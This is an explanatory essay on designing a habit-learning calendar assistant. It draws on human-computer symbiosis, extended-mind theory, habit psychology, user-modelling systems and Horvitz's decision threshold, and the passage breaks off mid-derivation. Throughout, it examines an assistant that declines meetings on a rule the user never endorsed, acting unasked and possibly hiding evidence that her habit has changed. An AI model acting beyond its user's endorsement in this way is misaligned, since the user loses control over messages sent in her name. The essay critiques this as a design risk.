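J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist, proposed "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. He predicted "very close coupling between the human and the electronic members of the partnership", in a passage quoted in *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*. Licklider contrasted this with older machines, which merely extended a human operator who supplied all the initiative and direction. Under symbiosis, people would still set the goals and judge the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares for decisions. Pulse's overnight research fits this division of labour quite well, but an assistant that declines meetings does not, because it makes judgements that Licklider left to people.

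Later writers use "symbiosis" for a closer connection than Licklider did. *Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways of working creatively with AI. In "support" the AI is a tool, in "synergy" it and the person contribute as partners, and in "symbiosis" their contributions cannot easily be separated. The paper characterises each by how independently the system can operate and how far people perceive it as an agent. Distinguishing these two measures is useful for habit-learning software, because a calendar that silently declines meetings can operate very independently while its user barely notices it.

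Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that people should think of AI as part of the self, in a "symbiotic" unit where human and machine do different work and constrain each other. People would keep responsibility for goals and values, and the AI would contribute things like pattern recognition. They think the danger is delegation without structure, and suggest requiring the AI to justify itself, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. These requirements are sensible for a calendar assistant too. Their proposed measure of symbiosis is less convincing. It includes the mutual information between the human's decisions and the AI's, roughly how well one can predict either from the other. An assistant that had copied its user's Friday habit would score well even if the user had never looked at the assistant, in which case neither would be constraining the other.

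"Teammate" is now the more common word for a partner, and McCarthy's review shows how much researchers disagree about what qualifies as one. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that a teammate must share goals and mental models with the others, put the group's needs before its own, value interdependence, know and fulfil its role, and trust the others and be trusted by them. They concluded that machines could not qualify. Other researchers would count software as a teammate if it makes decisions in its domain, copes with new situations and can coordinate with people. McCarthy finds the teammate view compelling and sees no reason the present shortcomings should be permanent.

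Better models may well fix the shortcomings in coordination, but that would not give the software and its user shared goals. A calendar assistant has no stake in whether the user's project succeeds, and if it declines the meeting where the budget is settled, it will not have to explain itself to the team. The company that runs it may have goals, such as keeping subscribers, that only partly overlap with the user's. Designers can still take useful questions from human teams, such as how members signal what they are about to do, without telling users that the software is on their side.

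Some researchers avoid both "tool" and "teammate" and instead study whether people and machines together do better than either alone. McCarthy cites a 2019 study of predictions in chemistry in which chemists were right about 66 percent of the time, the machine about 72 percent, and the machine guided by human intuition about 76 percent. This kind of comparison is useful for settling arguments about metaphors when there is a right answer to check against, but there rarely is one for questions such as whether somebody should have gone to a meeting on Friday.

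McCarthy advises designers to assume that users will treat intelligent software as a teammate whatever the designers decide, because people readily attribute minds and intentions to machines. Shneiderman had warned in 1997 that human-like presentation misleads users and weakens their sense of responsibility. If both are right, a calendar that writes "I thought you'd want Friday free" is riskier than one that writes "Declined: 18 of your last 20 Friday invitations", because only the second shows the user what the decision was based on.

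Animals can be partners without being like humans. Researchers cited by McCarthy point to dogs that hunt or search for explosives, which are useful because they can do things people can't. In vehicle automation, the best-known version of this idea is the horse-and-rider metaphor, which Frank Flemisch and colleagues developed at NASA in the early 2000s. A rider with a tight rein controls the horse quite directly. With a loose rein, the horse finds its own way along the path, but the rider still feels what it is doing and can take up the rein again at any time. In a car or an aircraft, control should likewise pass smoothly back and forth between the person and the automation, with each sensing the other's actions through the controls.

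Horses also learn habits. Those that pulled milk carts learned the round and walked to the next house by themselves, which saved the milkman effort as long as his customers stayed the same. For a calendar, a loose rein could mean declining routine invitations without asking, and a tight one could mean asking whenever the sender is new or the meeting is unusual. The metaphor works less well when the calendar acts. A rider feels the horse turn, whereas the calendar may act while its user is asleep. The rider can also correct a turn halfway, but an email is sent all at once. Finally, a horse has its own reasons to avoid a ditch, which gives an inattentive rider some protection, but the calendar has no comparable reason to avoid declining the wrong invitation.

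### Part of the mind

A more radical possibility is that the assistant is part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998) made the standard argument that a mind can include things outside the body in *The Extended Mind*. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, if he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have believed that instead.

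Gertler points out that the argument makes two claims. The first is that some processing outside the brain, such as a calculation on a device a person always uses, can be part of that person's thinking. The second, more contentious claim is that particular beliefs and desires can be located outside the brain. The calendar's sorting might count as part of the user's thinking even if its Friday rule is not something the user believes or wants.

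Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one. The Friday rule does badly on them.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | The learned Friday rule |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Otto rarely acts on such matters without consulting it | The software consults it every time; the user may never do so |
| Easy access | He carries it everywhere | Only if the assistant displays the rule and the service is running |
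| Automatic endorsement | He accepts what he reads | Possible, if the user has stopped checking |
| Past endorsement | He consciously accepted each entry and wrote it down for that reason | None; the software inferred the rule |

The missing past endorsement may not rule out counting such a system as part of the user's mind, since Clark and Chalmers call that condition arguable. People might pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* proposes replacing it with a condition based on transparency, in which consciousness has a central role. But if transparency only means that the user no longer notices the device, it is a poor test for software that acts. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a smart tennis racket that corrects its owner's movements during play.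 The racket feels to the player like a natural extension of the arm, yet it anticipates and changes the stroke, partly without the player's knowledge. Its seamless feel is therefore not good evidence that the player is in charge, although it would be with an ordinary racket.

Past endorsement also protects against entries that somebody else has put in. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When a word that had never been on the list turned up in their notes, they were highly confident it had been there all along. A user model that updates itself overnight adds entries the user didn't write, and this result suggests that people may not recognise which entries are theirs. The simplest remedy would be for the assistant to show the user the Friday rule once and ask whether to keep it, which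 would give the rule the endorsement it lacks.

Clark applied the idea to generative AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that building "hybrid thinking systems" from biological and other resources is basic to human nature, and that recognising this should change how people see AI's threats and promises. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, he says he expects people to get used to extending their minds with "more personalized A.I.", provided the stored information is properly integrated with what the biological brain knows. New Scientist reports that he also worries about what happens when online services fail.

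It is harder to say whether a system that acts without being asked can still be an extension of its user's mind. Clark has described human thinking as centred on the organism, which remains "the core and currently the most active element" even when thinking spreads into the environment. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this and considers arrangements in which the machine is at the centre and people extend it. An assistant that handles invitations and needs only an occasional click from its user looks rather like one of these arrangements.

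Yet starting unasked doesn't by itself disqualify the assistant from being part of the user's mind, because memories also come up when nobody is trying to recall them. A calendar that reminds its user, when an invitation arrives, that she hardly ever accepts anything on Fridays is acting much as a memory would. Sending the refusal is different because the user may not be there when it happens. People also act from habit without thinking, and those actions are still theirs, but they are present and can catch themselves halfway. The extended-mind description therefore seems reasonable for a system that prepares or suggests, but doubtful for one that executes a rule its user has never endorsed.

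### Midtended agency

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses the term "midtended" agency for cases where software helps to form a person's intention while the person is acting. These cases fall between an intention that a person forms alone and a notebook that passively extends memory. The paper starts from ordinary writing, in which people often find out what they mean by seeing what they have written, then keep or change it. A language model that completes sentences becomes part of this process. Barandiaran and Almendros write that it is "almost as if your shadow could push you" where you were already heading.

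Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo turned the idea into a definition. Midtension occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, such as a text, and the person keeps some sense of having authored it. In their opening example, which involves no computer, someone at a conference is criticizing a philosopher's writing but can't find the right word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker gratefully uses it. The speaker already held the opinion, but the colleague helped to complete it.

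The integration of person and system varies in width and depth. Width is how much context the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has read or written. Depth is how finely the system's contributions interlock with the person's. At the shallow end, the two exchange whole products or paragraphs, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo class as conversation. Midtension proper happens deeper, at the level of single words or notes and the movements that produce them. Devices connected to the body or brain would go deeper still.

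Agents that read their user's email and files have become very wide without becoming much deeper. When the calendar drafts a full refusal and the user sends it with one click, they are exchanging complete units, so this counts as conversation. Midtension would begin if the user started typing a reply and the assistant completed "I'm afraid Fridays are" with "when I try to get some writing done". That may be true and something she had never put into words, or it may never have been her reason and she keeps it because it sounds good. Either way, she has told a colleague that she writes on Fridays, and may well start to think of herself as someone who does. If the assistant sends the refusal without involving her, there is no midtension, because she adopts nothing.

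The definition's weak point is that it depends on a *sense* of authorship. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that people may adopt a suggestion because they would have written the same thing anyway, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that their own version would be worse. All of these cases can meet their definition. A designer who wants to know whether users endorse what they send needs a stricter test, such as whether users still change the suggestion when it is wrong.

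### Whether the software is an agent

Midtended agency involves only one agent, the person. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents in the full sense, although companies sell them under that name. They rely on an account from 2009, by Barandiaran and others, that belongs to the enactive tradition, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies. It sets three conditions:

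- **Individuality.** An agent produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** Its own continued existence makes some things good for it and others bad, so its norms come from itself.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** It is the source of its dealings with the environment and regulates them by those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions for agency. It builds its own membrane, needs sugar to keep going, and moves itself to where the sugar is. A hospital patient may get exactly what he needs from a nurse, but he isn't acting, because the nurse is the source of what happens. In people, Barandiaran and Almendros locate individuality in a self-sustaining network of habits from which the person's norms emerge. On this view, the habits that the calendar records are part of what makes its user an agent.

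Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail on individuality because people build and maintain them, and because it isn't clear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the trained network or the hardware. The models fail on normativity because engineers set the measure of error used in training and nothing is at stake for the model itself. A model's output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because the model learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and training on human feedback keeps it within bounds that people find acceptable, but the purposes are not its own. They are less strict about asymmetry. A model responds to prompts, but it also takes its own output as input, and with added memory, planning and tools it can initiate more of what happens.

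The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes nearly the opposite view and describes such systems as "agency without intelligence". In Barandiaran and Almendros's summary, he requires only that an agent can perform actions without outside control. They object that this would make any output an action. In their view an action needs a purpose, so reaching for a bicycle counts as one but being blown into it by the wind does not. They would reverse Floridi's phrase and call language models intelligence without agency, meaning the collective intelligence of all the people whose writing went into them.

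The two accounts disagree about whether an action needs a purpose that belongs to whoever performs it. A designer doesn't have to resolve this, because each account helps with a different question. Floridi's is the better guide to permissions, since software that can send email without supervision needs limits whether or not it has purposes. The enactive account is a better guide to what users can expect from the software, and implies that they shouldn't expect it to care. Noller, using a different argument, reaches the compatible conclusion that society should govern language models as parts of extended human agency and not as independent moral subjects, which keeps responsibility with people.

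Always-on agents with memory weaken some of the premises behind the enactive verdict. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes to himself. They describe the model as entirely driven by the prompt and unaffected by its own activity. OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet monitor things in the background and can act without a new message from the user. An incoming email may still trigger them, but sugar triggers the bacterium too, so responding to events can't disqualify them.

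The claim that a model's own activity doesn't affect it also fails once the system stores what it does. If the calendar assistant declines a Friday meeting and files that refusal with its user's own, next week's prediction will rest partly on the assistant's behaviour. After a few months, the habit could sustain itself without any further refusals from her. This is a little like the self-sustaining habits that make up an individual on the enactive account, although the assistant still doesn't maintain the computers it runs on.

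Normativity is the premise that holds up best. Barandiaran and Almendros overstate one piece of evidence for it when they say that models never realise their mistakes unless prompted, since they note elsewhere that reasoning models often have self-evaluation built in. But checking an answer against someone else's standard is different from having something to lose. If the Friday habit starts to harm the user's career, the calendar is not harmed. A designer therefore has to build in the concern that a butler, a colleague or even a horse would already have, for example by having the system check from time to time whether the user still wants the rule.

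### Background and face to face

The American philosopher Don Ihde described technology by how people experience it, which avoids the question of what the technology is. In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), he distinguished four relations. In an embodiment relation, people perceive the world through a device, as with glasses. In a hermeneutic relation, they read the device to learn about the world, as with a thermometer. In an alterity relation, they deal with the device as if it were another being, as with a robot or a cash machine. In a background relation, the device shapes their surroundings without drawing their attention, as central heating does until it breaks down.

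An ordinary calendar is something to read, so its relation to the user is hermeneutic. A calendar that learns habits moves between background and alterity relations, since it sorts invitations unnoticed most of the time and then suddenly asks the user a question. Users can easily miss its mistakes while it works in the background, and they may credit it with more understanding than it has when it addresses them. When to switch between the two is a design decision, and it would make sense for the assistant to address the user when it is about to do something unusual, not only when it needs a click.

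Ihde's relations describe one person's experience at a time, and the user's may differ from other people's. When the assistant refuses a request without telling the user, the refusal stays in the background for her, but the colleague who receives it reads it as a message from her. Neither of them experiences the assistant as an other, although it made the decision.

### Who declined the meeting?

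The descriptions differ most clearly over a refusal that the calendar assistant sends by itself, following a rule it inferred.

| Description | Who declined the meeting | What a designer would add |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user, but only if she could have predicted it | A preview and a switch for the rule |
| Assistant | The assistant, on her behalf | Instructions about which meetings it may handle, and good timing |
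| Partner or teammate | Both, if they share a goal, which they don't | The reason for the refusal and a way to object |
| Horse | The assistant, on a loose rein | A tighter rein for new senders and unusual meetings |
| Part of the mind | The user, if she has endorsed the rule | A request to confirm the rule before its first use |
| Midtended agency | Not the user, who adopted nothing | Suggestions she can reshape while replying |
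| Enactive account | No agent; the software carried out an operation | A regular check that the rule still serves her |
| Floridi | The assistant, as an agent without intelligence | Limits on what it can send |
| Ihde | Depends on the observer; the colleague thinks it was the user | A notice that brings the decision to her attention |

If the assistant only drafts the refusal and the user reads and sends it, nearly all of these disagreements disappear, because the user has declined the meeting herself, whichever description is used. A team that can't agree on how to describe its product can therefore still ship a version that drafts refusals. To ship one that sends them unasked, the team would need to decide what to tell a colleague who asks who declined the meeting.

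## Learning habits and knowing what they do not show

However a team describes the calendar assistant, its prediction about Friday is based on 18 past refusals. The psychology of habit helps explain why such a record can predict behaviour well and still be poor evidence of what the person wants now.

### How a habit outlives its purpose

*A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) defines habits as learned dispositions to repeat past responses. When a person repeatedly does the same thing in the same circumstances, usually for a reason, memory slowly links the two. Eventually the circumstances can trigger the response by themselves. Someone who buys a newspaper with their morning coffee may at first want the news, but after many mornings the sight of the barista alone prompts them to buy one.

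In diary studies that Wood and Neal review, people noted every hour what they were doing, and about 45 percent of the behaviours they listed tended to recur in the same place almost every day. A system can therefore predict a good deal of what its user will do from the place and time alone, without any understanding of the user.

A habit can continue without its original goal. A rat that has recently learned to press a bar for food soon stops if experimenters make the food unappealing, but a rat with long practice keeps pressing for a while. Similarly, when students moved to a new university, everyday habits such as reading the newspaper broke down if the move had changed the circumstances around them, and the students' goals did not explain the disruption. Habits also change slowly, so a few exceptions make little difference. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* adds that changing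 a person's intentions has limited impact on habit memory.

Some psychologists disagree and think a situation triggers a goal, which then triggers the action. In a study by Aarts and Dijksterhuis, students who often cycled were quicker to judge whether a bike was a realistic way to get somewhere if the researchers had first primed them with a relevant goal, such as going to class. Wood and Neal reply that the study measured judgements about cycling, not cycling itself, and Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) defend the same position in a later review. If habits depend on goals, behaviour should change fairly soon after the goal does, and the system's records will change with it. If they don't, a user may keep declining Friday meetings after her reason has gone, and the records will look just as consistent as before.

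### Habit, intention and endorsed preference

A designer therefore needs to keep three things apart.

| | What it is | The Friday example | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Behaviour that a familiar situation triggers because of past repetition | She declines almost as soon as she sees "Friday" | Repeated behaviour in similar situations |
| Current intention | What she means to do this time | She plans to attend this week because the budget is on the agenda | Her notes, her plans, or her answer if asked |
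| Endorsed preference | What she would stand by after reflection | She wants most Fridays free but not at the cost of missing every big decision | Her considered view, ideally more than once |

A log of behaviour directly records only one of the three, the habit, and only its outward pattern. Eighteen refusals show that she repeatedly did the same thing, but the log would look the same whether the situation triggered each refusal or she thought about each invitation and decided against it.

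Asking the user to explain a habit can produce an unreliable answer because, as Wood and Neal point out, people partly work out their goals from their own habits. If she is told that she declined 18 of 20 invitations and then asked why, she may give a reason that merely fits the number. It would be safer to ask about a particular case and its consequences, such as whether she wants to miss this Friday's budget meeting.

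### Finishing a loop

Software can find repetition without any theory of what the user wants. Cypher (1991) describes Eager, a program that monitors a user's actions in HyperCard, an Apple program for building stacks of linked cards. Suppose someone is copying the subject line of each message in a stack into a list. Eager compares every new action with the earlier ones. When it finds two that are similar, such as copying from card 2 and then from card 3, it treats the second as the start of a new round and checks each following action against its counterpart in the first round. If they all match, an icon appears and Eager highlights in green the item it predicts the user will select next. The user can carry on by hand to see whether the predictions are right, then click the icon to have Eager finish the job.

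Cypher gave seven people three tasks each and told them nothing about Eager. They completed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly in HyperCard, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17. Three people clicked on the icon immediately, three did so after several more steps by hand, and one never did. All seven were uncomfortable when Eager took over, so Cypher added a backup copy and a mode that pauses before each step. Eager had also sometimes appeared too early because of a trivial pattern, so the revised version waits for two complete rounds of the pattern, or three if it is very simple.

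Eager had an advantage over most habit-learning systems because its user was in the middle of the task. Somebody who has just copied two subject lines very probably wants to copy the third, so the repetition was good evidence of a current intention. But Eager couldn't handle repetitions spread out over time or patterns with conditions, and it rejected a loop after a single mismatch. It would not have found a pattern in 20 separate Friday invitations, two of which were accepted.

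### Comparing new situations with remembered ones

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) targets weekly and monthly habits, and one of its two prototypes is a calendar agent. The agent stores each situation as a list of features, such as who called the meeting and how important that person is to the user, together with what the user did. When an invitation arrives, the agent compares it with every stored situation, giving more weight to features that have been associated with particular actions in the past. It then takes the closest few situations, say five, and picks the action the user took most often in them, counting closer situations more heavily.

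The agent also computes a confidence level, (1 − A/B) × C. A is the distance to the closest example of the predicted action, divided by the number of such examples among the five nearest cases. B is the same ratio for examples of other actions. C is the share of the five that are near enough to count. Suppose all five are near enough, four are refusals, the closest at a distance of 0.2, and the fifth is an acceptance at 0.5. Then A is 0.2/4 = 0.05, B is 0.5/1 = 0.5, and the confidence is (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. This value measures how clearly the new case resembles one group of old cases more than another. It is not a probability, and the formula does not ensure that the agent is right nine times out of ten when it computes 0.9.

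The agent compares this number with two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold it makes a suggestion, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acts without asking. The user sets both separately for each kind of action, so she can demand more confidence before the agent does something hard to reverse.

Because the agent keeps individual examples instead of reducing them to rules, it can explain a suggestion by pointing to similar earlier cases, and the user can teach it with made-up examples. The agent adds a new case to its memory only after the user has approved the action. This prevents the problem described earlier, in which a calendar treats its own refusals as further evidence of its user's habit, but only if the agent doesn't count a failure to object as approval.

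Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven eventually made mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. However, the users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning. They also wrote that the approach makes sense only when the work is repetitive and different people repeat different things. If everybody handled Friday invitations the same way, a fixed rule would probably do better.

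### Written statements about the user

Maes and Kozierok had to choose the features by hand. A language model can instead read whatever is on the screen and write down what it infers. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system of this kind, which they call a general user model or GUM. It works in five steps:

1. **Observe.** Software captures screenshots and notifications, and a model turns them into text.
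2. **Audit.** The system blocks material that the user would probably not want it to keep, such as a bank password.
3. **Propose.** A language model explains what an observation suggests, writes a statement about the user, and rates its confidence in that statement from 1 to 10.
4. **Retrieve.** The system searches for related statements it already holds.
5. **Revise.** The model rewrites old statements in the light of new ones, and raises or lowers its confidence.

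The paper illustrates the last step with two statements about its first author. One is that he looks at ice cream recipes from time to time while writing, and the other is that he sent some to a colleague during a meeting. Each has a confidence of 6. The revised statement, with a confidence of 10, is that he is "regularly distracted" by ice cream recipes. The system has turned two things he did into a more confident judgement about his attention. That judgement may well be right, but a language model makes the inference while rewording the statements, where it is easy to miss.

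In Shaikh and colleagues' first evaluation, 18 people each ran the system on their last 200 emails and marked a sample of its statements as true or false. They judged 76 percent to be true, including all of those with the highest confidence. A version without retrieval and one without retrieval or revision were about as accurate, but participants preferred the full system's statements in direct comparisons. Its win rate was 62 percent, against 46 and 42 percent for the simpler versions. Its confidence ratings were also better, with a Brier score of 0.17 compared with 0.36 without retrieval. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better.

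The paper calls the system well calibrated, which seems generous, since a system that attached a confidence of 0.76 to every statement would have had a Brier score of about 0.18. In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79 percent of the sampled statements to be true, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. The errors came mainly from too little confidence, which is safer than too much if confidence decides whether the system acts, but a designer still couldn't read such a number as a probability. Models newer than the 2025 ones in these studies may do better, and a designer can check this with the same test.

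The second study also tested Gumbo, an assistant built on the user model. Participants rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant likes to start a document outlining how a new idea relates to her own work, and Gumbo detected this habit and prepared such an outline unasked. About a fifth of the suggestions were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. The five participants knew the research team directly or through a mutual acquaintance, so their ratings are weak evidence of how strangers would react.

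Several of the errors came from the data available to the system. One participant said the emails in that account weren't representative of their life. In another case, the system inferred a recipient's interests from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence. True statements also caused problems. For example, the system inferred that a participant was unhappy with their job, and people disagreed about whether such statements were useful, funny or judgemental. Shaikh and colleagues also recognise that an accurate model could help people indulge in things that don't really benefit them, such as cancelling meetings with an adviser to make time for ice cream. More accurate statements about behaviour would not solve this problem, because a habit is not necessarily a preference the person endorses.

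### Routines in phone records

*PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger record, two months of Android use by 91 people. It distinguishes one-off actions from preferences and routines. A preference fills in what a vague instruction leaves out. If a user says only "order some coffee", for example, the agent can use the app she always shops in. An agent could anticipate a routine, such as checking the weather at seven every morning, without any instruction.

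To find preferences and routines, the researchers treated the first 80 percent of each person's records as history and compared the rest with it. They scored each later action by how closely it resembled earlier ones and how consistently those had occurred at the same hour and in the same kind of setting. Annotators then checked the candidates, which left 775 examples of preferences and 215 of routines. Users had only three to five routine interactions each on average, and some had no clear routine, so two months of data may reveal few things to automate.

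Their agent groups similar records into prototypes, which it updates daily. For preferences, it compares the wording of the request and the sequence of taps that followed. For routines, it also requires that the pattern recur often enough and in a stable setting. On a score from 0 to 100 that penalises early mistakes most, an agent running the Qwen3-VL model scored 52.9 with complete instructions and 26.6 with vague ones. Adding the memory raised the score for vague instructions to 42.3, recovering more than half of the loss.

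Routines were harder for the agents. Lyu and colleagues tested whether agents would make a suggestion in the 215 routine situations and stay silent in 100 others. With GPT-5.1 and the researchers' memory system, the agent made suggestions in 81 percent of the routine situations, but also in 49 percent of those where it should have stayed silent. When the agent had only recent records, that second figure was 62 percent. Several other models made a suggestion almost every time.

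The reported precision of 78 percent is the share of interventions that came at a suitable moment. It depends on the mix of situations, two thirds of which called for help. On a real phone, most moments don't call for help. If one in ten did, only about 16 percent of the same agent's interventions would be well timed (0.1 × 0.814 well timed against 0.9 × 0.49 badly timed).

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one suitable dataset and that the method struggles with new users. Another limit is that the benchmark rewards an agent for anticipating what the person did next. If someone opened a shopping app every night and wished they didn't, suggesting the app at the usual hour would count as a success.

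### When Fridays change

Let p be the chance that the user refuses a Friday invitation. Before seeing any replies, the calendar assistant could treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After r refusals in n invitations, the average value of p is (r + 1)/(n + 2). For 18 refusals in 20 invitations, that gives 19/22, or about 86.4 percent. This is slightly below the raw rate of 90 percent because the prior has the same effect as adding one refusal and one acceptance to the record.

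Suppose the user has been declining because she collects her daughter from school on Fridays. The school then opens an afternoon club, and she refuses only one of the next four invitations. A calendar that uses all 24 replies would estimate the probability of a refusal at 20/26, or 0.769, and would still prepare one. A calendar that uses only the last four would estimate it at 2/6, or 0.333, and predict that she will come.

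The estimate from all the data is stable but slow to reflect a change. Even if she accepted every invitation from now on, it would take another 14 to bring it down to 0.5. The estimate from the last four responds faster but uses little data, so it is less certain. Its standard deviation is about 0.18, compared with 0.07 for the original estimate. Chance alone could also move it. If she kept refusing nine invitations in ten at random, about 5 percent of runs of four would contain at least two acceptances and push the estimate to 0.5 or lower.

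A designer can also choose something in between by keeping the old replies but counting them for less.

| Weight given to the first 20 replies | Estimated chance of a refusal |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.769 |
| Half | 0.688 |
| A quarter | 0.591 |
| A tenth | 0.475 |
| None | 0.333 |

The prediction changes from refusal to acceptance when each old reply counts for less than an eighth of a new one. The right weight depends on how often people's circumstances change and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so no formula can supply it. Maes and Kozierok's agent deletes its oldest example when its memory is full. Shaikh and colleagues have the language model choose a rate of decay for each statement, so that a statement about finishing a doctorate fades more slowly than one about fixing a bug. This is sensible, but their formula reduces weights quickly. If the lowest score on their ten-point scale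 enters the formula as 0.1, a statement loses about three quarters of its weight in searches within a week, which is a problem for a habit that occurs only on Fridays.

Checking how surprising the new replies are may be more useful than choosing between the estimates. If the old habit still held, the chance of seeing at most one refusal in four would be about 1.6 percent. That is a good reason to stop relying on the pattern and ask the user whether something has changed, which is quicker than waiting for 14 more meetings.

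This assumes that the user answers the invitations herself. If the assistant had been sending refusals on its own since the twentieth invitation, she could not have accepted the next three, and the record would show 22 refusals out of 24. A system that acts on a habit can therefore hide the evidence that the habit has ended, unless it regularly leaves some decisions to the user.

New users raise the opposite problem, because with no replies the formula gives an uninformative 1/2. A 1994 article by Maes, quoted by Elon University, suggests that an agent could also learn from agents assisting other users. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) first train an assistant on the simulated daily lives of 1,000 characters, so that it learns how preferences about things like timing and tone tend to vary. They then adjust it on the user's own device through simple feedback.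 In a study with 34 real participants, people reported more satisfaction and trust as the assistant adapted over several sessions. This starting point is better than 1/2, but it describes people in general, so a calendar that used it would probably be wrong about this user's Fridays until it had data from a few of them.

### What a thermostat cannot sense

A learning thermostat has the same difficulty as the calendar, because it can detect what people do but not why they do it.

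A thermostat registers the same turn of the dial whether someone turns up the heat because they have a cold, because a guest is staying or because they always want the room warmer at that hour. It could therefore learn to keep raising the heat after the cold has passed or the guest has left.

One remedy is to let people mark an action as an exception, so that the system doesn't learn from it. The calendar, for example, could offer "decline just this once" beside the ordinary button. This works only if the user knows at the time that the case is exceptional. The mother who collected her daughter every Friday for months would have had no reason to press that button.

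### The same scene with a different meaning

Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an AI Act?*, provide terms for what the thermostat lacks. The *scene* is everything an observer could identify, such as the people, objects, surroundings and activity. The *context* is what the scene means to the person in it. The same living room can be in one's own home or a friend's, and people behave differently in each. A third group, *human behaviour factors*, affects how likely an action is. It includes the person's attitude to the action, whether they feel they have the opportunity and ability to do it, their motivation, and a trigger. Motivation can be automatic, as with habits, or reflective, as with plans.

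In their main example, someone gets on a bus after work and listens to music on a phone. A log would list the bus, the time and the app. In the model's terms, the person is automatically seeking brief relief after a stressful day, and an agent that suggested a language lesson at that moment would have understood the scene but missed the context. The same applies to the Friday invitations. The sender, hour and subject line may be exactly the same before and after the school opens its club, but once it opens, three o'clock on a Friday is no longer when the user fetches their daughter.

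Jung and colleagues say they have not yet validated the model empirically. It also doesn't explain how a system should get from the scene to the context, which is the hard part because they place context inside the user's head. The model works best as a checklist. A team can check which of the calendar's features describe the scene and which, if any, concern what Friday afternoon means to this user, though for the assistant in the example they all describe the scene.

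Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, raise a more basic objection to learning from the past. A system that anticipates needs by extrapolating from someone's history can offer only what that history already implies. This works well for routines, but people also have needs they haven't recognised and so have never acted on or asked about. Kaur and colleagues call these unknown unknowns, and argue that better statistics won't reveal them. A confidence score covers only the possibilities the system represents, so it can be well calibrated even when those possibilities leave out what matters.

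The calendar can estimate the chance of a refusal to three decimal places, but it considers only whether the user will accept or refuse. Perhaps her team now makes its important decisions in the Friday afternoon meetings she refuses, and she has been losing influence without realising why. Her replies would not reveal this, and the most helpful suggestion might be to ask her colleagues to move the meeting.

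Kaur and colleagues support their case with a survey of existing approaches, none of which they think fully supports finding unknown unknowns. Their argument is about how these systems are designed and isn't backed by an experiment. It applies more strongly to a calendar that counts refusals than to one with a language model, which has general knowledge that didn't come from the user's history. The model could read the minutes of the Friday meetings and point out what she has missed, much as Gumbo offered some people help they hadn't thought of asking for. But the system would then be guessing about a need that its user has never shown, and it would have no record to check the guess against. Kaur and colleagues accept this, and hold that the less a system can justify its understanding, the easier its actions should be to reverse. Asking her about moving the meeting would meet that standard,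 but writing to her colleagues to propose it would not.

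## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

A calendar assistant that estimates an 86.4 percent chance that its user will decline a Friday invitation must also consider what would happen if it were wrong. A much lower probability would justify acting if a wrong guess only opened a window that she could close, but 86.4 percent would be far too low if a wrong guess could make her lose a job. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out a rule that combines the probability of being right with the consequences of being right or wrong.

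### Four outcomes and a threshold

The rule starts from a goal that the user may or may not have, such as declining a meeting. The system can act on that goal or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for the user.

| | The user has the goal (G) | The user does not have it (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| **The system acts (A)** | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) |
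| **The system does not act (¬A)** | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) |

The system doesn't know which column applies. It has only a probability, p, that the user has the goal, given the evidence so far. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two utilities, weighted by how likely each column is:

- Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)
- Not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

The system should make whichever choice has the higher expected utility. If acting is better when the user has the goal and worse when she doesn't, the two are equal at exactly one probability, which Horvitz calls p*. Above p* the system should act, and below it the system should leave things alone. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting terms gives:

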